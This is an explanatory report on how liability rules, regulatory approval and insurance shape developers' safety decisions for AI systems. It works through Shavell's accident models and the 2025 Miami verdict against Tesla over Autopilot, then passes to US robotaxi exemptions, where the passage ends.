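# How liability, regulatory approval and insurance shape safety-critical AI

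## How liability, approval rules and insurance act on a developer's decisions

An AI system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include software that drives a car and software that sets the order in which a radiologist reads brain scans. Whether a system is safety-critical depends more on its use than on its technology. An image classifier that sorts holiday photographs can do little harm, but it becomes safety-critical when it is used in a car to detect pedestrians.

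Governments can regulate safety-critical AI directly, through technical requirements such as the distance within which a car must stop when a person steps into the road. They can also act indirectly, through rules that leave the design to the company but change what each design costs. Liability law determines who pays after an accident. Approval rules determine what a company must show, and how long it must wait, before it can sell. Insurance determines how much of a loss the company can pass to others, and at what price. The line between direct and indirect regulation is blurry, because a regulator that asks for evidence of safety without prescribing a design will still push companies towards one design if the evidence for that design is cheaper to gather.

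### Liability rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School who worked out much of the economic theory of accident law, starts from two rules in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Under negligence, a party that causes harm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts mostly keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

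Under strict liability, a judge or jury needs to know that the defendant caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care would have been reasonable and how much the defendant took. Some care is nearly impossible for them to observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. A developer's choice of which rare road situations to simulate before release is plausibly similar, since an outsider would find it hard to evaluate years later. A company therefore has little legal reason under negligence to spend money on care that no court will see. It has a strong reason under strict liability, because it avoids paying damages for any accident that the care prevents.

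When standards are unclear, however, companies tend to take more care than the standard requires. They cannot predict how a court will judge them, and extra care can cost less than the risk of losing a lawsuit. This effect could be large for a technology with few decided cases.

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller answer for harm from a defective product, and the defect can lie in the design or in a missing warning as well as in a badly made unit. In the United States it protects people who never dealt with the manufacturer. New York's highest court took the decisive step in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), after a wheel collapsed on a car that the injured man had bought from a dealer. Lawyers often call product liability strict, which is only partly right, because the victim still has to prove a defect. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the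 World of Autonomous Vehicles*, keeps the two apart: truly strict liability would make a carmaker pay for any accident its vehicles caused, defective or not. (His own proposal for driverless cars is a strict rule with the damages going to the state.)

### Permission to sell and permission to operate

Under premarket approval, a product cannot be sold until a regulator has examined evidence of its safety and given permission. American regulators treat the riskiest medical devices this way. Type approval suits mass-produced goods, such as cars in Europe. An authority examines a representative example of a design, and the maker may then sell every unit that matches it. The United States instead relies on self-certification for cars. The maker declares that the vehicle meets the published standards and starts selling it, and the regulator may check afterwards. An operating permit covers a service,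 such as a robotaxi fleet, and the authority that issued it can limit, suspend or withdraw it.

These arrangements differ mostly in when the developer bears the cost. With premarket and type approval, the cost comes in the months before launch, when a young company has no sales. Self-certification makes launch cheap but leaves the maker exposed to a recall. With a permit, the regulator can withdraw permission for as long as the service runs. Software complicates all of these arrangements because a company may rewrite the product every few weeks, and somebody has to decide when an update turns an approved design into a new one.

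### The basic accident model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the simplest version of a company's problem under strict liability. The company chooses how much to spend on safety, x. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x), though each further dollar buys less than the one before. An accident does harm L. The best result for everyone together is the x that minimises x + p(x)·L, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. The company minimises something else:

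x + q·p(x)·min(L, A)

Here q is the chance that the company has to pay for harm it has done, and A is its assets, which cap what anyone can collect. If q is 1 and A is at least L, the two expressions are the same and the company spends the right amount. If q is below 1 or A is below L, it generally spends too little.

In an invented example, a company runs a small fleet of driverless delivery vans. Each year there is a 20% chance of a serious accident, which would cause $10m of harm. Spending $1m on safety work would cut that chance to 5%, reducing expected harm from $2m to $0.5m. The $1.5m reduction is more than the work costs, so the company would do the work if it always had to pay for the harm it caused and was able to.

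Suppose instead that only half of victims recover anything, perhaps because the others cannot show what the software did. The work still costs the company $1m but now saves it only $0.75m, so the company skips it. The company also skips the work if every victim wins but it has only $4m. An accident then costs it $4m, however large the harm, and the work saves 15% of that, or $0.6m. In both cases, the work would benefit society as much as before. With these numbers, the company does the work only if q times the amount it can lose is about $6.7m or more.

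Economists call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. In the example, suppose a court would treat the $1m of work as reasonable care. A company that does the work then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the work removes its whole expected bill instead of three quarters of it. If the company has $6m, the work saves it $0.9m under strict liability and $1.2m under negligence, so it does the $1m of work only under negligence. If it has $4m, it doesn't do the work under either rule.

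The two problems need different remedies. Where victims often fail to recover, Shavell would raise damages to L/q when they succeed, which here means $20m in half of the cases. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, money awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. But raising the award has no effect on a company with only $4m, which already can't pay the full $10m. Either someone else has to be made liable, for example its parent company, or the company has to be charged smaller amounts at a time. A yearly charge equal to expected harm would be $2m without the safety work and $0.5m with it. The small company could pay that, and the lower charge would make the safety work worthwhile. A regulator would have to know the accident probabilities to set the charge.

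Lawmakers can also require anyone entering the business to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude parties that ought to take part. A start-up might have enough assets to cover the harm it should expect to cause, but too few to meet a requirement based on the worst harm it could cause.

### What an insurer changes

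Insurance can sometimes solve the problem of a developer having too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. It also creates moral hazard, meaning that the developer has less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how well the insurer can observe the developer's behavior.

If the van company with ample assets has full cover at a flat premium, it pays the same whether or not it does the safety work. The work saves it nothing, so it stops doing it. The insurer expects this and has to charge $2m. If the insurer can instead inspect the vans and price the policy to the risk, it charges $2m without the work and $0.5m with it. The company then saves $1.5m on its premium by spending $1m on the work, which fully restores its incentive.

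An insurer that cannot see the work could set a deductible, so that the company pays the first part of any claim. To make the $1m worth spending, the deductible would have to be about $6.7m. That would leave only a third of the loss insured, and it would help only if the company had $6.7m to lose.

The company with $4m would rather not buy insurance. It expects to lose $0.8m a year if it is uninsured and careless, but would pay $1.5m in premium and safety work if it were fully insured and careful. Insurance is the more expensive option because three fifths of every claim it covers is money the company could not have paid itself. Shavell finds that this discourages even risk-averse companies from buying insurance, which is the usual argument for making it compulsory. Compulsory insurance works well when the premium reflects the risk. The $4m company would then pay either a $2m premium without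 safety work or a $0.5m premium plus $1m for safety work, so it chooses to do the work.

Compulsory insurance at a flat premium can weaken a company's incentive to invest in safety. A van company with $8m and no insurance does safety work because it saves the company $1.2m. If the company has to buy full cover at a flat rate, it loses that incentive. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200m that has to hold $1bn of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility might train its operators well to protect its $200m, but with insurance it may let the training slip if the insurer cannot tell. Insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour, and much of what makes an AI system safe is behaviour, such as testing, handling near misses and deciding to delay a release.

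Insurers have tools other than price. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists monitoring, safety conditions on cover, refusal to insure, coaching, and refusal to pay when a client has broken the policy's terms. Insurers can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, says insurance has a net regulatory effect when these activities outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Scholars have long disputed how often this happens.

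### What a delay costs

Approval rules affect the same calculation through delay. Suppose the van service earns $0.2m for each month it operates, and a regulator refuses permission to any company that has not done the safety work. A company that applies without doing the work loses six months, or $1.2m, and still has to do it, so it does the work first. This is also true for the company with $4m, even if no victim ever sues, because the regulator's leverage comes from the delay.

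Slow approval can also discourage safety improvements. Suppose the regulator would approve the vans as they are, and the $1m buys a new emergency-braking system that the reviewers have never seen and need three extra months to assess. The delay raises the total cost of the work to $1.6m. Even a rich company facing certain liability would save only $1.5m by adding the system, so it would submit the older design. If the extra review took two months, it would choose the new brakes. Whether slow approval improves safety therefore depends largely on whether it delays the risky version or the improved one.

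### Care and activity

The company chooses how much to operate, including how many vans, miles and cities, as well as how carefully. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first developed this distinction between the level of activity and the level of care. The two main liability rules lead to different levels of activity. Let z be the amount of activity and b(z) the benefit from it. The best outcome maximises b(z) − z·(x + p(x)·L). Under strict liability, the company maximises the same expression. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it maximises b(z) − z·x and operates more than is best.

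Suppose the van company considers expanding to a second city with the same risks, where it would earn $1.2m a year after ordinary running costs. The safety work costs $1m and leaves $0.5m of expected harm, so expanding would be a net loss of $0.3m to society. Under strict liability, the company stays out. Under negligence, it does the safety work, ignores the remaining harm and expands for a gain of $0.2m. A newcomer with $4m would enter even under strict liability, because it can skip the safety work, expect to lose $0.8m to accidents and still come out $0.4m ahead.

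Who the victims are also matters, because customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, while pedestrians have no say in which vans a company buys. In Shavell's analysis, buyers who could see each product's risk would give manufacturers enough reason to be careful even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk, no manufacturer can charge more for being safer, so without liability none would try to be. If buyers underestimate the average risk, negligence liability still makes manufacturers careful, but people buy too much. Strict liability corrects this by including the expected harm in the price. Buyers' beliefs about an AI product depend heavily on its name and marketing, so labels also affect safety.

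A legal rule may thus change a developer's other decisions without changing how much it spends on safety. A carmaker worried about liability can build driver assistance, which steers and brakes under the supervision of a human driver, instead of an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task under stated conditions. A court can then place some of the fault for a crash on the driver. A developer can also launch where permits come fastest, or stay out of places where juries award large damages. It can add warnings, or describe its product's purpose so narrowly that a lighter approval route applies. Long reviews and insurance requirements favour well-funded companies, while strict liability without compulsory insurance can favour companies with too little money to pay damages.

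### Why use liability and regulation together

If companies can escape liability for some of the harm they cause, a lawmaker could require the safety work instead. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches by asking whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Private parties usually know their own circumstances better, which favours liability. Harms too large for a company to pay for, or too hard to trace for victims to sue over, favour regulation. Liability has an advantage on administrative cost because courts do nothing until somebody suffers harm, but the cases that do arise are expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that victims receive.

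By this reasoning, AI products should not all be treated the same way. When a self-driving van hits a cyclist, there is a known victim, a known vehicle and probably a recording. When a diagnostic program misses one more tumour in every fifty than it should, there may be no patient who can prove that the software caused them harm. The program's q is therefore low, which strengthens the case for checking it before sale.

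The model of liability and regulation makes the argument for combining them more exact. The regulator knows how much harm companies do on average but not how much each one would do, so it has to set one standard for all. With regulation alone, the best standard suits the average company, so safer companies spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard. The regulator can then lower it, which reduces some of the safer companies' unnecessary spending.

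Shavell illustrates this with parties who could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When regulation is used alone, the best rule requires them to spend $86.12 on care. The results below are for different levels of the parties' assets and different chances that a victim sues.

| Assets and chance of suit | Better tool on its own | Best standard with both | Parties for whom the standard matters |
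|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, liability is too weak to add anything to regulation. In the other two rows, combining liability and regulation works better than using either alone. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something that the companies do not, as an agency might if it collected incident reports from every operator. If the risk is higher than companies believe, the best standard in one version of the example rises from $70 to $81. If the risk is lower than they believe, the regulator does best to set no standard.

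This theory uses made-up numbers, and Shavell claims only that it roughly matches actual law, which he notes interest groups also shape. Its neat division between liability and regulation is hard to find in practice. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) criticizes American courts for making themselves into "little regulatory agencies" in product liability and medical malpractice. Regulation also leaves a gap, because a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still does. A standard for safer vans therefore does not stop the company from running too many of them.

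The model also bears on whether obeying the regulator should protect a company in court. American law generally treats regulatory requirements as a minimum, so meeting them is not enough to protect a company, but there are exceptions. A compliance defence lets a company defeat or weaken a lawsuit by showing that it met the requirements, and preemption displaces state law, including lawsuits under it, where federal law governs. A complete defence of either kind would remove a dangerous company's reason to do more than the standard requires. In the example, the regulator would then have to raise the standard back to $86.12, and the safer companies would again pay for precautions that are not worth their cost.

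## Tesla's Autopilot and the 2025 Miami verdict

Autopilot is the driver assistance system in Tesla's cars. In the 2019 Model S, it combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. It was a Level 2 system on the automation scale set by the Society of Automotive Engineers, a standards body, so the human was still the driver and had to watch the road. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla partly responsible for a death in a crash, even though the driver admitted he had not been looking at the road. The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, tests how much a company is protected from liability when it leaves a human in charge.

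### The crash

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road with little lighting, a few miles from his home. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, but it continued to steer itself.

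About a minute later McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

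McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs but had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he had ignored its warnings to pay attention. He had learned that he could pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn it on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to Autopilot.

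### What the plaintiffs argued

McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News, which left Tesla as the defendant at trial. Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The risk-utility test resembles negligence because the jury must decide whether the maker should have chosen a different design.

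The plaintiffs' first complaint was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. General Motors was already using geofencing, which blocks a feature by location, to keep its rival Super Cruise system on suitable roads. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had also recommended such limits to six carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. Tesla was one of the six and did not reply.

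The plaintiffs also said that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car checked for hands on the wheel, and they argued that it should have used a camera. One of their experts, Alan Moore, said that Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns. That looks like the cheapest of the proposed changes, and given McGee's record it is also the easiest to connect to this crash. The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the obstacles.

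In its post-verdict motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. Florida courts judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and Tesla's automatic braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. This is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaints about geofencing and the week's suspension, since neither measure requires a car that can stop itself.

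Tesla's better argument was that people dropped phones and ran that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee could have done the same in any car. The plaintiffs' other main expert, the engineer Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Bloom still sent the question of causation to the jury. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes and that there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, had found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The evidence of complacency was fairly strong for Autopilot drivers as a group but weaker for McGee that night.

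The plaintiffs' second claim was that Tesla had failed to warn. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that nothing is more obvious than the danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's publicity made that less clear. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a German survey that Tesla had commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

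Bloom dismissed two other claims. The plaintiffs suggested that a mistake in AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, which they could have proved without showing that the design was defective. She rejected this because a manufacturing defect affects a particular unit, and nothing showed that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended. A flaw in every copy of a program is therefore likely to count as a design defect, which in Florida takes expert testimony to prove. She also dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla's marketing stayed in the case only as evidence of what drivers expected and of how badly the company had behaved.

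### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129m, of which $70m was for Angulo's injuries and $59m for the death. Tesla's share came to $42.57m. The jury then added $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57m.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60m. Leaving aside legal costs and the effect on other lawsuits, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought the chance of a verdict this large was below about 25%. Tesla had some reason for confidence, since many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial.

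Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In car cases, the manufacturer's conduct must have shown "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because the safety board had warned Tesla, there was evidence that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot by location, and Tesla's public statements had arguably misrepresented the risks.

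The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability, so it is hard to say which of these persuaded it. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says the plaintiffs based their claim for punitive damages on Tesla's marketing. Cummings, in a podcast interview that Tesla attached to its motion, thought the jury was punishing Tesla for covering up crash data. Tesla blamed the late evidence on a mistake and says Bloom had found no bad faith before the trial. But in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

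This uncertainty makes the verdict less useful as a guide for other companies. A company that wants to avoid a similar award could geofence its system, tone down its advertising or hand over crash data sooner, but it can't tell which of these would have saved Tesla the $200m.

### The appeal and Florida's cap

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case.

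Several outside groups filed briefs on July 9, 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the finding of liability stands, they want the punitive damages removed, or at least cut to three times the net compensatory damages. According to Electrek, they mainly argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation and that Bloom failed to apply Florida's cap.

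The cap limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but the parties dispute which compensatory figure to use. The plaintiffs use the full $129m, which would allow up to $387m in punitive damages, while Tesla uses only its own share, which would allow up to $127.71m. Tesla cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), in which the jury found $300,000 of harm and put half the fault on the defendant. The Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the defendant's $150,000 share.

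The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, adds the hypothetical example of a company that is 1% responsible for $1m of harm. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under the plaintiffs' reading it could face $3m in punitive damages. Tesla's reading looks stronger because *Coates* supports it.

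The three-to-one limit has an exception for a defendant that knowingly did something unreasonably dangerous purely for unreasonable financial gain. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that also supports Tesla, says the plaintiffs gave up that exception at a hearing. Tesla has also pointed to a pre-trial agreement that it claims applies the limit, as Electrek (2026) reported.

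Tesla argues separately that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount it owes in compensatory damages. The Supreme Court has suggested this one-to-one limit for cases in which compensatory damages are already substantial. Tesla also argues that it should owe no punitive damages at all, citing *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a Florida appeal decided in February 2025 that also concerned Autopilot. The court in that case ruled out punitive damages because the system was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards and came with repeated warnings.

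If other courts follow *Banner*, complying with the standards of the day would be a defence against punitive damages, but not against compensation. Bloom declined to follow *Banner*, saying that the court there had a less developed record, with no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger or that Tesla and other carmakers could have avoided it. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the plaintiff in *Banner* asked for punitive damages only after the exchange of evidence was complete.

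Shavell's formula for punitive damages, harm divided by the chance of paying, is one way to compare the possible results. The last column below applies it in reverse, showing the chance of paying at which each total would make Tesla's expected bill equal to its 33% share of the harm.

| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total | Matching chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m | 18% |
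| Florida cap on Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m | 25% |
| One-to-one constitutional limit | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m | 50% |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m | 100% |

On this reasoning, a three-to-one cap deters enough as long as at least one victim in four recovers damages. But the 33% share may be the wrong starting point, because a design change that prevented the crash would have prevented all $129m of harm. If Tesla should weigh the whole amount, the full award is right when Tesla pays in 53% of cases, and the capped award is right when it pays in 76%. The one-to-one limit would then be too low even if every victim recovered damages.

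American courts don't set punitive damages this way, and the Constitution partly prevents it. As Tesla points out, a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. But the economic reason for multiplying damages is that other victims were not compensated.

The same rule affects the comparison with regulatory fines. Tesla compares the $200m with the maximum federal penalty of $21,000 per vehicle, counting only McGee's car. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cites the $105m maximum for a related series of violations. That seems a better comparison for a design shared by a whole fleet, and the jury's $200m award is still almost twice as large.

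### Why makers prefer to keep a human driver

The district court's order mentions a Tesla commercial that described a car driving itself and said, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The line was meant to praise the technology, but it also describes how liability works at Level 2, where both sides' experts accepted that the operator is in control and responsible for what happens.

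The driver bears much of the liability. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault, as the jury found McGee to be, would collect nothing from Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Most comparative-fault rules bar plaintiffs who are mainly to blame for their own injuries. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who were not at fault, so McGee's share reduced what Tesla owed them but did not eliminate it. Of the Autopilot cases that had got this far, theirs was the first with a third-party victim, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

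A hypothetical example shows the effect on design. Suppose better driver monitoring costs $1m and would prevent $2m of expected harm. If the company were liable for all the harm, as a maker might be when its system is the driver, monitoring would save it $2m in damages, so it would install it. If a human driver gets two thirds of the blame, monitoring saves the company about $0.67m when the victims are bystanders and nothing when the victims are the drivers. Without punitive damages, the company would leave the monitoring out in both cases.

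The boundary therefore gives companies an incentive to automate more of the driving while a human stays legally in charge. This is awkward because people pay less attention to a machine that seems reliable. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had acknowledged that highly automated systems can make operators complacent. When that happens, the law treats the lapse mainly as the driver's fault, even if the design made it more likely.

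Tesla also had a business reason to let people use Autopilot widely. Musk has acknowledged that Tesla uses data from customers' driving to improve the software. The plaintiffs alleged that the company delayed fixing known problems so it could keep collecting that data. Geofencing would have reduced the miles driven on Autopilot, which would have reduced both the data collected and the accidents. In Shavell's terms, geofencing restricts the level of activity as well as increasing care.

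The Miami verdict reduces carmakers' protection from liability but doesn't remove it. A carmaker can no longer assume that an inattentive driver will take all the blame when the victim is someone else. The verdict changes little for drivers who are themselves injured. Tesla's planned robotaxis would have no human driver to share the fault with.

### What Tesla changed

A regulator directly prompted the clearest product change in the court record, which came before the verdict. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not ensure that drivers paid enough attention and that the name was misleading. Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 in response to the agency's preliminary findings. Cummings thought the remedy would probably have prevented McGee's crash, because it would have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

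The recall did not add geofencing, which was the plaintiffs' main demand. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, and noted 20 crashes after the recall. *Benavides* had been in the courts since 2021, so fear of liability may have contributed to Tesla's decision to issue the recall. However, the order attributes the recall only to the regulator.

The Washington Legal Foundation says that Tesla had also made earlier changes, studying how drivers used Autopilot, refining its warnings and adding features to reduce misuse. The foundation presents these steps as proof that Tesla cared about safety and does not credit lawsuits for them.

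Tesla's documented responses to the verdict have been mainly legal and political. Electrek, citing state records, reports that a lobbying firm recently began working for Tesla in Florida on liability for driver assistance. A state senate bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make these systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on March 13, 2026, though its sponsor can file it again next session.

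In the accident model, successful lobbying lowers the company's chance of having to pay but doesn't change the chance of an accident. A larger verdict makes both lobbying and safety work more valuable to the company.

### Do large awards discourage safer technology?

Tesla and its supporters say that the verdict will lead to more deaths by discouraging driver assistance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls it an "innovation tax". It notes that the plaintiffs claimed the Model S needed geofencing, driver cameras and braking for obstacles outside the lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs these features. Tesla could therefore have reduced its risk of liability by selling a car without driver assistance, even if that car would have crashed more often.

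The Chamber adds that juries judge old designs with hindsight, a particular problem when technology changes quickly. The crash happened in 2019 and the jury heard about it in 2025, by which time a feature the car lacked may have become common. Extra features can also add risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind.

These are serious arguments, but the first depends on how much safety Autopilot adds. The Washington Legal Foundation cites the National Safety Council, which associates driver assistance with fewer crashes and insurance claims. That finding covers a range of features, including automatic emergency braking, and doesn't show that automated steering makes rural roads safer. Tesla published figures showing far fewer accidents on Autopilot, but the plaintiffs said the figures misrepresented the true rates.

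The argument also assumes that a company facing liability would drop the feature instead of changing it. Super Cruise suggests otherwise, since General Motors sold driver assistance with geofencing before McGee bought his car. Suspending Autopilot for a week after a driver repeatedly misused it would have left it available to attentive drivers. The Washington Legal Foundation warns that the plaintiffs' theory could extend to seat belts and airbags, because any safety feature may make some people careless. Unlike Autopilot, however, seat belts and airbags do not take over part of the driving, and their makers do not suggest that the driver is hardly needed.

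Electrek, which has been critical of Tesla, accepts that the argument about deterring innovation has serious academic support. It replies that punitive damages finally make a company pay for overselling its system, and that a company sanctioned for withholding crash data has a weak case for relief. That reply justifies some punishment but doesn't show that $200m is the right amount. If Tesla had offset its liability by charging more for Autopilot, buyers would have paid closer to the system's full cost. An unpredictable award is harder to build into a price, and a smaller company might leave the feature out instead.

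## Robotaxis in the United States: vehicle standards and operating permits

A robotaxi carries passengers with an automated driving system in control, so no human driver shares the blame for a crash. A company has to get its cars onto the road before any question of liability for an accident arises. In the United States, the federal government sets standards for the vehicle, while states decide who may operate it, much as they have always licensed drivers and written traffic laws.

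The split worked well enough when the car and the driver were separate. In a robotaxi, the driver is software inside the car, and no federal standard covers how well it drives. When NHTSA ruled on an application from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in July 2026, it acknowledged that in deciding on exemptions it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Any general test of the driving before launch therefore has to come from a state, and some states check very little.

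### How a car without pedals gets an exemption

A company may not sell a car or put it into service unless the car meets every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. The manufacturer certifies this itself. Certification is easy for a robotaxi based on an ordinary car because it still has a steering wheel and pedals. For this reason, Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, has needed no exemption for its current fleet, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Most robotaxis and driverless heavy trucks now on American roads have not needed one either, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

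Many of the standards assume a human driver, so a company that removes the driver's controls has trouble meeting them. It can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), NHTSA's Federal Register notice of Zoox's application, describes the procedure.

1. The company picks one of four legal grounds. Zoox argued that meeting the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. An applicant must also show that the exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of the federal safety law. Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, for relief from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors, wipers and lamps.
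2. The company submits its evidence. According to Sidley, NHTSA now expects to see where the car will operate, how far the company has tested it, how the company will monitor it, how it deals with emergency crews and what it does when something fails. Zoox sent nine appendices and then answered more questions.
3. NHTSA asks for public comments. It gave the public 30 days from March 11, 2026, more than six months after Zoox had applied.
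4. NHTSA decides. NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law allows.
5. NHTSA sets terms, which it can change later through what it calls Operational Authorizations.

The process took Zoox a little over eleven months. NHTSA has admitted that Part 555 is badly suited to deciding such cases quickly, according to the law firm Baker Donelson in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

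The safety showing is narrow and does not require NHTSA to find that the software drives as well as a person. A typical question, in Axios' example, is whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as one with a brake pedal.

Baker Donelson reports that Zoox's authorization from NHTSA requires it to have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather and send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorization, and Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle if the agency sees an imminent danger.

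Zoox has in effect received a federal operating permit as part of an exemption from equipment rules. Waymo has no equivalent because its cars have steering wheels, even though nobody uses them. NHTSA can still order recalls and demand crash reports from both companies. Zoox faces closer oversight because its cars lack pedals, although the software is probably the larger risk in both companies' cars.

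### The Origin, the Zoox robotaxi and the Cybercab

Three companies have removed the controls and dealt with the same rule differently.

General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise unveiled the Origin, a shuttle with facing seats and no steering wheel, in 2020. They asked for an exemption in 2022 and never received it. GM halted the project in July 2024, taking a charge of about $0.6bn, and Cruise turned to a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary small car. Regulatory uncertainty was part of the reason, according to *Robotaxi或迎历史性松绑 美国拟取消刹车踏板硬性规定* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. It can't have been the only reason, since Cruise had lost its California permits nine months before the project was halted.

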